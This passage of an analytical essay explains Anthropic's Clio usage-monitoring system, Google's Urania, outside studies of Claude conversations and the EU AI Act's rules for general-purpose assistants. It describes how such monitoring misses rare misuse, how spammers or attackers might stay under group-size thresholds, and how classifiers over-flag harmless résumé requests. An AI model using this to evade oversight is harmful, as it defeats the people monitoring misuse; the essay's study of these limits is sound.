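Next, an algorithm called k-means divides the vectors into k groups, where k is a number that Anthropic chooses and may run into the thousands. The algorithm starts with k centres and assigns each vector to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. It is trying to make this sum as small as possible:

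Σ ‖xᵢ − cᵢ‖²

Here xᵢ is the vector for conversation i and cᵢ is the centre of its group. If vectors had two numbers instead of 768, the vector for Ruth's conversation might be (2, 7). Its squared distance would be 1 + 1 = 2 from a centre at (1, 6) and 36 + 16 = 52 from a centre at (8, 3). The conversation would therefore join the first group.

A larger model, originally Claude 3.5 Sonnet, names each group. It receives 50 random summaries from the group and the 50 nearest from outside it, then writes a short description and a name that fit the first set but not the second. Ruth's group might be named "Advise on beekeeping and hive management".

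Thousands of groups are too many to read, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. It proposes broader headings, puts each group under the one that fits best, and renames the headings to suit what they contain. An analyst could start at "Help with home and hobbies", open "Advise on keeping animals", and find the beekeepers' conversations.

### Groups from the data or categories fixed beforehand

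Under Cowork's list, Ruth's request might have counted as data analysis. That label would be correct, but nobody at Anthropic would have learned from it that beekeepers were using Claude.

Fixed categories are better for counting than Clio's groups because they stay the same from month to month, whereas two Clio runs on the same conversations produce different groups. A small change in how Claude words its summaries can split one topic into several groups. Clio also puts each conversation into only one group, although about 10% of conversations on Claude's website covered several topics in May 2026. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) recommends that researchers use fixed categories to measure how common something is, and Clio's groups to learn what each category contains.

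Clio also only partly avoids the limit on tests, because somebody still has to write the question that Claude answers about each conversation. If the question is what task the user wanted done, the summary will mention hive weights but probably leave out Ruth's remark that she has had nobody to talk to since her husband died. An analyst looking for lonely users would have to think to ask about loneliness.

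### Accuracy and cost

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations that Claude had written in 15 languages on 20 broad subjects. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right subject, compared with 5% for random guessing. It assigned 84% correctly in a second artificial set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

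The 94% figure is weaker evidence than it looks that Clio can discover unexpected uses, because the researchers supplied the 20 subjects. Clio formed the small groups itself, but then only had to put each one under a subject. In a separate test, the researchers let Clio choose its own headings and judged the results by eye. Most were sensible, but a large share of the geopolitics questions ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", a heading that an analyst looking for unusual uses could easily skip.

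The researchers also checked Clio's output on real conversations. Of 200 summaries, 96% were accurate, and the main fault was leaving out some topics from long conversations. Such omissions could cause Clio to miss new uses, since people may first try one as a side request while doing something else. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, assuming an average of 1,000 tokens each. Summarising the conversations accounts for $45.00, naming the groups for $3.75, and building the hierarchy for $0.06.

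### What Anthropic found

In October 2024, Anthropic ran Clio on a million conversations from free and Pro accounts. Web and mobile app development made up more than 10% of them and education more than 7%. There were also thousands of smaller groups, and Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the announcement that accompanied the paper, lists a few that were "perhaps surprising". People used Claude to interpret dreams, analyse football matches, prepare for disasters, get crossword hints and play Dungeons & Dragons. They also asked it to count the r's in "strawberry", a trick question language models were known for getting wrong. Conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely than others to be about elderly care.

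Most of these uses are harmless, and some are valuable. Developers have particular reason to know that people use assistants for disaster preparedness, because someone may act on a wrong answer in an emergency. But Anthropic reported no new test or change to Claude as a result of these discoveries. It said much more about how it had used Clio against misuse.

In late September 2024, Clio identified a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was acceptable on its own, since small businesses often ask for such keywords. Anthropic's staff examined the accounts, found an automated network producing spam, and removed it. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time could not have caught the network, however accurate it was, because the evidence was the similarity between accounts. Searching for identical text might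 also have failed, because spammers can vary their wording. Clio compares meanings, so it still grouped the differently worded requests together.

Anthropic also uses Clio when it expects to have missed some risks. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer's desktop. The company had red-teamed this ability but thought it could not anticipate every risk. It therefore had Claude pick out conversations that involved operating a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of them. Anthropic says the results helped it refine its safeguards and act against some accounts. It did not describe the harms it found, so outsiders cannot tell whether any were new to the company.

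Before the US elections that November, Claude selected any conversations about American politics or voting, and staff reviewed the groups that Clio made from them. Many groups were benign, such as explanations of the political system. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules already prohibited. Here Clio mainly found further examples of a misuse that Anthropic had anticipated.

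### Harmless requests that looked dangerous

A safety classifier can also make mistakes when people use an assistant in ways its designers did not expect. To look for such errors, Anthropic had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was, on a scale of 1 to 5, in a random sample of 500,000. It then compared the average rating for each group of conversations with how often its existing classifiers had flagged that group. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the groups where they disagreed were the ones to examine for classifier errors.

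The classifiers often flagged requests for help with résumés. Anthropic suspects that the personal information in a résumé made these requests resemble attempts to track or target someone. The classifiers also flagged programming questions about security or networks, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Without the context of the game, a list of weapons, attacks and damage probably resembles violent content.

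These errors matter because Anthropic uses classifiers to block conversations and act against users, as well as to count harms. A job applicant whose request is blocked loses a useful service and may not know why. To find such errors, testers need harmless examples that look harmful, and the Dungeons & Dragons players supplied some that few testers would have invented.

The comparison also showed that the classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit material, which Anthropic's rules forbade. They flagged only 60% of the conversations in a group of requests for an "uncensored novel" with extreme sexual and violent content.

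Claude's scores also come from a model, so they are not an independent standard. They correlated well (0.84) with human reviewers' judgements on 200 conversations, so disagreement between them and the classifiers is a good reason to look more closely. Anthropic said it could use such patterns to improve the classifiers but did not publish error rates before and after any change.

### How Clio protects privacy

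Clio has four layers of privacy protection when used for research. Claude leaves private details out of the first summary. Clio then discards any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. When Claude names the remaining groups, it again has instructions to omit private details. Finally, a model checks the descriptions and removes any that could still identify a person, a small group or a specific organisation.

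Tamkin and colleagues measured how often private information remained at each stage for 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the original transcripts contained it, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Another model, which had been right 98% of the time on a prepared test, made these judgements.

This is good evidence about ordinary conversations, but weaker evidence about what a determined attacker could do. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) ran their own copy of Clio on invented conversations and showed that an attacker could extract private medical facts from those conversations. Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filtering and tighter access.

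### Why rare uses stay hidden

The rule against small groups protects people whose requests are unusual enough to identify them, but it also hides unusual requests. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with Claude in some period, Clio samples one million of them, and the minimum group size is 50 (Anthropic has not published the real minimum). A use would then need about 5,000 conversations before Anthropic could expect it to appear. If 300 people each asked once for help with a new type of fraud, the sample would contain about three of their conversations.

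Removing the minimum group size would not necessarily reveal rare uses, because k-means puts every conversation into some group. Anthropic's cost estimate assumes groups of 100. In a group that size, three requests about fraud might go unnoticed because the group's name, "Explain online payment systems", would describe the other 97.

The most dangerous uses may be among the rarest, since a single person seeking a weapon could do more harm than thousands of spammers. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. A classifier can catch a single case, but only if somebody has already defined the harm it should look for. Both methods can therefore miss a use that is rare and unforeseen.

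Filtering conversations first, as Anthropic did for the elections, helps somewhat. If Clio examines only conversations about payments, it can include far more of them, and the 300 fraud requests might form their own group. However, this requires someone to guess beforehand that payments are worth examining.

Anthropic also keeps the exact number of groups secret, because people running a spam network could use that number to work out how much they can send without forming a visible group.

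### What changes when Anthropic looks for misuse

For safety investigations, Anthropic uses a version of Clio without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check. This lets Anthropic see groups of conversations that come from only one or two accounts and trace results back to those accounts, which it must do to ban anyone. Authorised staff may also read conversations that Anthropic's systems have flagged as breaking its rules.

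But this version lacks much of the protection built into the research version. A description of a small group may describe only one person, and no model removes descriptions that are too specific. Users have to trust Anthropic's internal rules instead. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Tamkin and colleagues write that the company takes no automatic action based solely on Clio's groups, which is sensible because its classifiers had flagged many innocent people.

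The tradeoff seems justified for a spam network, where the same pattern across many accounts gives investigators a reason to look further. A broad search for anything odd is harder to justify, because most odd requests are like Ruth's and the company has to search before it knows which kind it will find.

### Privacy with a mathematical guarantee

Clio's privacy depends on how well its models follow instructions, and this could change whenever Anthropic replaces a model. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a system from Google that does not depend on this. It satisfies differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what a system publishes. Let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by a single conversation. A system M is differentially private if, for any set E of possible results,

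Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

The smaller ε and δ are, the less the results can reveal about whether a particular conversation was in the data. Systems add random noise to achieve this.

Urania also turns conversations into vectors and groups them, but it adds noise when choosing the centre of each group. It then adds noise to the size of each group and skips any group that appears too small. For a sample of conversations in each remaining group, a model picks up to five keywords per conversation from a list of roughly 200 keywords. Urania counts the keywords, again with noise, and a model writes the group's description from the most common ones without seeing any conversation. Even if a model ignored every instruction about privacy, it could not reveal more than the limit allows.

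This makes unexpected uses harder to find. If the list has no word for bees, Urania might describe Ruth's group as "agriculture, measurement, forecasting". Noise can also push an empty group over the minimum size, and Urania then gives it random keywords and describes a use that does not exist.

Urania's privacy guarantee prevents it from finding very rare uses. Leaving δ aside, a use that appears in n conversations can raise the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^(nε). With ε at 0.04, the factor for ten conversations is about 1.5. If a report had a 1% chance of mentioning a type of fraud that nobody had attempted, ten attempts could raise that chance only to about 1.5%. For 100 conversations the factor is about 55, so larger groups can show up. Clio also hides rare uses, but Anthropic could change that by removing the minimum group size it chose, whereas Urania can't reveal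 them without weakening its guarantee.

Google has since used Urania on real data. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses…*, examined 2.1 million conversations in which people used Gemini to create or edit images. They kept the total ε across all their statistics to at most 0.04 and excluded groups of fewer than 50 conversations. They found about 800 groups in five areas, including marketing, education and architecture.

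The researchers dropped conversations that fitted "none of the above", and kept recreational groups only if they matched trends already known from the press and social media. This made comparisons clearer, but it most likely removed any unanticipated uses, which the study was not trying to find.

Researchers are still looking for better compromises. *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods with strict privacy guarantees, including Urania. One of the others has a language model write the categories without seeing any of the data. This is very private, but it brings back the problem of fixing the categories in advance.

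### Outside researchers ask their own questions

Until 2026, Anthropic's own staff decided what to study with Clio. That spring the company, which had renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, let three outside groups design studies: METR and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic (2026) published early results in August. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations from April and May.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, a Stanford study by Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), attracted attention for finding that people trust Claude with serious work. The researchers had Claude rate each task by whether a mistake could be undone, who would see it and how much damage it could do. They classed 44% of tasks as consequential and another 12% as high-stakes. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves. High-stakes tasks were most common in legal and financial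 guidance, where they made up about 24% of conversations.

Anthropic said that over half of Claude conversations were consequential, but the 56% figure covers only conversations that Claude could assess. Another 34% of all conversations contained no task to rate, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. The definition of "consequential" is fairly broad, since it includes work that affects people outside the user's organisation. Even so, 12% of tasks rated high-stakes is a lot for a product that people also use for trivial tasks.

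People seemed to take more care when more was at stake. They used Claude's answer unchanged in 21% of conversations about the most trivial tasks and 13% of those about high-stakes ones. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also longer, averaging 12.4 turns compared with 6.5 for the most trivial. Some people may have edited an answer after the conversation ended.

The other two studies were still unfinished in early December. In Oxford's early results, users' moods were more positive when Claude was warmer. METR's early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

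### How much depends on the wording

Claude answers whatever question a researcher writes, even if the conversation contains very little evidence for an answer. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a hypothetical study of people's attitudes to running. If the question has no "not applicable" option, Claude might conclude that someone who asked for book recommendations dislikes running because they prefer to sit down. Likewise, if the question is what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in all of them.

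Anthropic's staff usually revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups could not, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They practised on WildChat, the public collection of ChatGPT conversations, where they could read the transcripts and check Claude's answers. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's own traffic, and some questions that had worked on it gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic withheld all the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that the wording had made them misleading.

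The Stanford team tested each of its questions on ten WildChat conversations. At first, Claude's answers matched the researchers' own only 56% of the time. The researchers rewrote the questions until all the answers matched, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because they adjusted the questions to fit those same ten conversations. The 94% accuracy from 2024 doesn't show that Claude can judge the stakes of a task either, because that test concerned topics.

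Group names need similar caution because Anthropic instructs Claude to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps people find misuse, but it can also lead Claude to label ordinary legal help "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic recommends against using such names to estimate how common a harm is.

### How independent the studies were

The contracts allowed the researchers to publish findings inconvenient for Anthropic. The company could review their work only for privacy, confidential information, accuracy, and details that might help people break its rules. It also released the aggregate data, so others can check the calculations.

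Anthropic still controlled much of the research. It chose research groups it already knew and trusted, and it paid for the Clio runs and carried them out itself. It reviewed the groups of conversations before sharing them, and removed or altered some that described how users had got around its safeguards. The removed or altered groups accounted for less than 5% of conversations in each study, but they may include some of the most interesting unexpected uses. The researchers never saw the conversations, so they could not check whether Claude had understood them. The studies also did not include business customers.

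Before releasing the data, Anthropic gave it to privacy specialists at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users. They failed, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project using phrases in the group's description. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the audit assumed too weak an attacker. Anthropic considers the attack they worry about possible but impractical.

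Anthropic plans to raise its minimum group sizes substantially in future studies. Larger minimums would make it harder to identify a tool or a person, but also harder for outside researchers to find rare uses.

### What other developers disclose

OpenAI publishes usage data through a programme called Signals. *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, covers messages from individual ChatGPT accounts between July 2024 and September 2026, and the company reports on organisations separately. According to *Data download*, software removes identifying details from the messages before classifiers sort them, and no researcher reads the text. Anyone can download the figures.

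Signals measures things OpenAI chose in advance, such as who uses AI, where adoption is growing fastest and what people use it for. This makes it better than Clio for tracking a known use over time but worse for finding one that nobody has identified. Google's image study derived its groups from the data but covered only one kind of request.

Companies also have a commercial reason to disclose little. Tamkin and colleagues point out that competitors can learn about a company's customers from its usage data, and that this discourages publication even when the public would benefit. A company may have especially good reason to keep a newly discovered harmless use quiet, since it could become the next product.

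## The EU AI Act: how a law based on intended purpose treats general-purpose assistants

Anthropic built Clio voluntarily and chooses which uses to look for. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law on AI sold or used in the EU, attaches legal duties to particular uses. According to the European Parliament's briefing on the law's timetable, *AI Act* (2025), the European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the Parliament and national governments later added a chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in between, so lawmakers had to fit assistants into a scheme designed for products with a known purpose.

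### Why product safety law starts from a purpose

To test a product, a manufacturer needs some idea of how people will use it. A chair maker checks that a chair holds a seated adult, and is responsible if it collapses under one. The chair's intended purpose also limits the maker's responsibility, which doesn't cover someone who uses the chair as a sled. But people do stand on chairs to change light bulbs, and a maker who didn't allow for this would be ignoring an obvious danger.

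Product law therefore tends to cover some uses beyond a product's stated purpose. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope and definitions*, covers products that consumers are likely to use "under reasonably foreseeable conditions", even if the maker did not intend them for consumers.

The AI Act bans a few practices and places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are safety components of products such as surgical robots, and others serve a use listed in Annex III, such as marking exams, scoring credit or sorting CVs. A program built to sort CVs fits this scheme easily, because its maker knows what it is for and can test whether it puts older applicants at a disadvantage. A general-purpose assistant can also sort CVs, but its developer may never have tested it on CVs.

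### What the Act means by purpose and misuse

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, advertising and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). A provider is, roughly, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. How people actually use the system is not part of the definition.

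*Article 3* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in point 13 as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Misuse in this sense need not be harmful. If a company describes a tool only as a programming aid, using it to plan a holiday is misuse, provided the company could reasonably have foreseen that use.

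Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can build into many other systems. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before release. The Act distinguishes the model from the system people use, so GPT-4o is a model and ChatGPT is a system. OpenAI makes both, so it can have duties for each.

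These definitions leave it unclear whether an assistant sold for almost any use is "intended" for recruitment. Paragraph 12 of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, proposes that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses and the system is high-risk. The draft singles out uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given the system's abilities.

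DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026) reads this as a presumption that broadly marketed assistants are high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for a final version.

### An employer ranks job applicants

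Suppose a haulage firm in Ghent receives 200 applications for a dispatcher's job. A recruiter pastes the CVs into a general-purpose assistant, asks for the ten best candidates and interviews only those ten.

Point 4(a) of Annex III, quoted in Glacis' *Is Employment AI High-Risk Under EU AI Act?*, covers recruitment systems intended to filter job applications and evaluate candidates. The firm could not avoid the rules by pointing out that a person chose whom to hire. *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) explains that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human makes it. Here, the assistant eliminated 190 people before anyone read their applications.

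The Act exempts some minor tasks, and DLA Piper suggests that putting CVs into a common format or scheduling interviews could qualify. But the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, and scoring individuals on their suitability for a job almost certainly counts as profiling.

Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider has most of the duties. It must assess risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after release. The firm using the system, called the "deployer", has lighter duties under Article 26. It must follow the instructions, assign a competent person to oversee the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using the system.

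Which company counts as the provider depends largely on how the developer described the assistant:

| | Developer promotes the assistant for any kind of work | Developer consistently excludes ranking applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant high-risk before the firm uses it? | Yes, under the draft guidelines | No |
| Who has the provider's duties? | The developer | The firm, if its use counts as changing the purpose |
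| Must the developer help the firm comply? | Yes, as the provider | No, if it clearly ruled out high-risk use |

The right-hand column follows from Article 25(1)(c), under which anyone who changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Our haulage firm would then have to document and test a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

It is unclear whether pasting CVs into an assistant counts as changing its intended purpose. DLA Piper writes that the user of an assistant defines its intended purpose, but this seems to conflict with Article 3(12), under which the provider defines it. CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that CDT Europe, a digital rights group, has asked the Commission to specify when a deployer becomes a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines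 on Article 25.

### What a developer's ban achieves

A developer might try to avoid all this by using its terms of service to forbid customers from ranking job applicants with its assistant. Under the draft guidelines, that prohibition is not enough if the company's examples or advertising promote the same use, for instance by showing a recruiter with a shortlist on its website. The limits have to be clear and consistent in everything the company publishes.

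A ban that meets this standard keeps the assistant out of the high-risk category and, if a customer ignores it, moves the provider's duties to the customer. It can also free the developer from having to help the customer. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote Article 25(2) in July 2026. If someone else makes a developer's system high-risk, the developer must now give the new provider technical documentation, information about known failures, and access for testing, unless the developer "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

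(The drafting is clumsy. Read literally, the exception also cancels the sentence that stops treating the original developer as the provider. It goes on to mention only the duty to cooperate, so that is probably all lawmakers meant to remove.)

The ban gives the applicants much less protection. Neither Article 25 nor paragraph 12 requires the developer to check whether customers obey it, and a firm that ignores it takes on duties it has no practical way to fulfil. A large employer with a legal department will probably buy a specialised recruitment tool instead, but a small one may keep using the assistant, most likely without knowing that it has become a provider.

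### Which rules apply in December 2026

None of the high-risk duties apply to the haulage firm yet. The Act had set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on Annex III uses, but the standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026. The guidelines were also late. IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The Omnibus postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months.

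| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Original list of banned practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 |
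| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 (postponed from 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (postponed from 2 August 2027) |

Article 25 takes effect with the high-risk rules in December 2027, so until then nobody becomes a provider by changing an assistant's purpose. Data protection and discrimination law already apply to the firm's shortlist.

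Even then, a system already on the market will be exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. For a lift or a scanner, that could take many years. Developers change their assistants every few months, so their exemption may not last long, though it is unclear how large an update has to be to count as significant.

### Use that starts before the rules

The Act's division of duties assumes that an organisation knows which AI systems it uses and for what. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) shows that this may often be false. It draws on interviews with 32 executives and managers at 27 Australian organisations that provide communications, energy or water. These organisations are under strict security rules and adopt new technology cautiously.

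Participants at 26 of the 27 organisations described "shadow AI", meaning staff using AI tools without approval. The other organisation had blocked unapproved tools early. Staff used ChatGPT and similar assistants to draft reports and emails, understand regulations and write code. In several organisations, they had started before there was a policy. One participant recalled that by the time the rules were introduced, "people were already using ChatGPT", and approved alternatives did not fully replace it.

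Some of the use involved software the organisation had already approved. Suppliers switched on AI features in existing products, sometimes before anyone had assessed them. One participant described staff using approved technology, with data they were allowed to see, in ways nobody had assessed. An organisation that keeps a careful list of its AI systems would miss these uses because they involve no new system.

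Participants described mostly minor incidents, though these included a privacy breach and the uploading of engineering drawings. One organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Many participants doubted that blocking would work, since staff could switch to their own phones, where the employer would see nothing. Several preferred to monitor use and talk to staff about it.

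The interviews recorded managers' impressions, so an estimate such as "80 or 90% of people" is a guess. None of the reported uses involved ranking job applicants, and Australian organisations may differ from European ones. But a recruiter in Ghent could easily do the same. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body using an AI system "under its authority", and it is debatable whether the firm would meet that definition if she used her personal account against company policy. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a think-tank report, argues that real AI supply chains are often far more complex than the Act's fixed roles.

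### Separate rules for the models

The chapter added for general-purpose models applies regardless of intended purpose. Under Article 53, every provider must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers must also document the model and give information to companies that build on it, unless they release it under a free and open-source licence. That exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents.

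Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable models and could significantly affect the EU market and spread widely, for instance by harming public health or fundamental rights. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet these duties. Companies sign it voluntarily.

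Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had stopped its pre-release tests for manipulation only three months before the Code appeared.

The Code also requires signatories to draw up their own list of risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society, using research, past incidents and what they know of similar models. They then decide which of these risks are systemic. Their evaluations must include open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour rather than check for a known fault. After release, they continue to collect evidence for the risk assessment from sources such as user feedback, incident reports, public forums and privacy-protecting analysis of how people use the model.

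This is the part of the EU's rules best suited to problems nobody foresaw, because it requires companies to keep looking for them. Someone at the company also has to be responsible for acting on what it finds. OpenAI launched its April 2025 update to GPT-4o even though some of its testers had felt that something was off. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring how they are managed, and providing assurance that this management works. Signatories must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and information.

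The Code has limited legal force. The European Parliament and Council noted in the Omnibus that only following a formal standard, not a code, can create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested such a standard for general-purpose models.

The Code also covers only systemic risks, which excludes most of the uses in the earlier cases. The risk from one firm's shortlist is clearly not systemic. If thousands of firms used the same assistant and it marked down the same kinds of applicant, the effect on fundamental rights could be widespread. But a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, and a much weaker model can also rank CVs, so the risk might still not qualify.

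### Who should answer for a foreseeable use

Business groups objected to paragraph 12 during the Commission's consultation, which closed on 23 July 2026. *Draft EU guidelines could classify more AI systems as high-risk, industry warns* (Borak, 2026) reports that the groups feared the paragraph would classify general-purpose AI as high-risk. BSA (2026), a trade association for software companies, complained that the draft treats general-purpose systems as high-risk if their makers have not prevented every possible high-risk use. It wants the Commission to delete the sentence about feasible and foreseeable uses and judge a system by its intended purpose, not by how other companies reconfigure it.

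BSA has a good textual argument. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider has communicated and treats foreseeable uses separately, as outside that purpose. The Commission's draft repeats this distinction in paragraph 10, but paragraph 12 uses foreseeability to help decide what the purpose is. However, BSA overstates what the draft requires. A provider has to exclude high-risk uses clearly and consistently, which is much easier than making them impossible.

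The practical objection is stronger. The Act requires providers to test a high-risk system against measures suited to its purpose. A developer whose assistant is intended for everything in Annex III would need suitable measures for every use listed across its eight areas, which include education, policing, migration and the courts. This is the same problem of a missing specification, but here failing to comply can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

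The easiest response for a developer would be to refuse anything that looks like a high-risk use, but this would also deny help to people the law is meant to protect. Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their résumés, and a filter against ranking applicants could easily block an applicant who asks how her CV compares with a job description.

The banking association AFME says its members are mostly deployers and would prefer systems to count as unsuitable for high-risk uses by default. Banks would then know which products they could safely buy. DIHK, which represents German chambers of commerce, wants more legal certainty about intended purpose and responsibilities.

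On the other side, the newsletter writer abeldantas argues in *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act* that the separate rules for general-purpose models are not a "free pass". Today's models will assess a job applicant or a borrower when asked, and the Act regulates such assessments because of their effect on the person. The applicant loses the same opportunity whether the employer used a recruitment program or a chatbot. It would be odd if a company could avoid responsibility for a use by selling a product that also does many other things.

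CDT Europe also wants broader coverage, arguing that the draft reads Annex III too narrowly in places and does not adequately address automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output even when a person formally makes the decision. Automation bias weakens the industry's case for leaving responsibility with the user, since a recruiter who trusts the ranking will not catch its mistakes.

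Each side has a point, because the two companies know different things. The haulage firm knows the job, can see who applied, and chose to use the assistant. Only the developer can test how the model treats thousands of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. It therefore makes sense to divide the duties between them and require them to share information, which is roughly what the new Article 25(2) does. However, its exception weakens this requirement, because a developer can avoid sharing anything by publishing a clear prohibition that it never enforces.

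### When the developer can see the use

Developers often have data on how people already use their assistants, and once a use appears in that data, they can't plausibly call it unforeseeable. Suppose an assistant has 500 million conversations a week and one in 10,000 involves ranking job applicants. That makes 50,000 conversations a week, enough for a tool like Clio to identify them as a group.

Under Article 3(12), however, the assistant's intended purpose would stay the same until the provider started to promote the use, because it depends on what the provider publishes. Anthropic did this when it noticed people using Claude Code, a programming tool, for office work and built Cowork to sell to them for that use. If a developer did the same with recruitment, its assistant would become high-risk because of the advertising, even though the model and its risks to applicants had not changed.

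Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to reassess the system's risks using what it learns after release. But a developer that has kept its assistant out of the high-risk category does not have this duty, even if it can see in its own data that thousands of employers use the assistant to rank job applicants.

If a developer's duties depend on what it knows about how people use its assistant, it has a reason not to analyse their conversations, because it could then truthfully say it was unaware of a use. "Reasonably foreseeable" is better read as an objective standard, meaning what a competent developer would have expected, whether or not this one did. Under that reading, OpenAI could hardly have called personal advice unforeseeable in 2025, since people had been confiding in chatbots since the 1960s. But a strict version of this standard would push companies to search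 private conversations more thoroughly, and it would still not cover uses too rare to show up in them.

The Act's newest prohibition, in force under Article 5 since 2 December 2026, bans AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It covers systems intended for this, as well as any system for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and whose provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to "correct observed or reported misuse". A company that sells a general image generator therefore can't defend itself by saying it intended other uses.

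The duty to correct misuse covers misuse that nobody predicted, so a provider that receives a report of a new way around its filters has to respond even if no competent tester would have thought of it. The standard for a reasonable response depends on the system, because a company that runs its model on its own servers can do more than one that has published the weights.

It is less clear whether a provider must look for misuse. The Omnibus's introductory text mentions abuse detection as one possible safeguard and suggests that companies in control of their systems could track and report cases, but it requires neither. The ban also covers only material that almost nobody defends. If the same rule applied to recruitment or medical advice, someone would have to decide which of the uses a developer observes are misuse, and many of those uses help the people involved.
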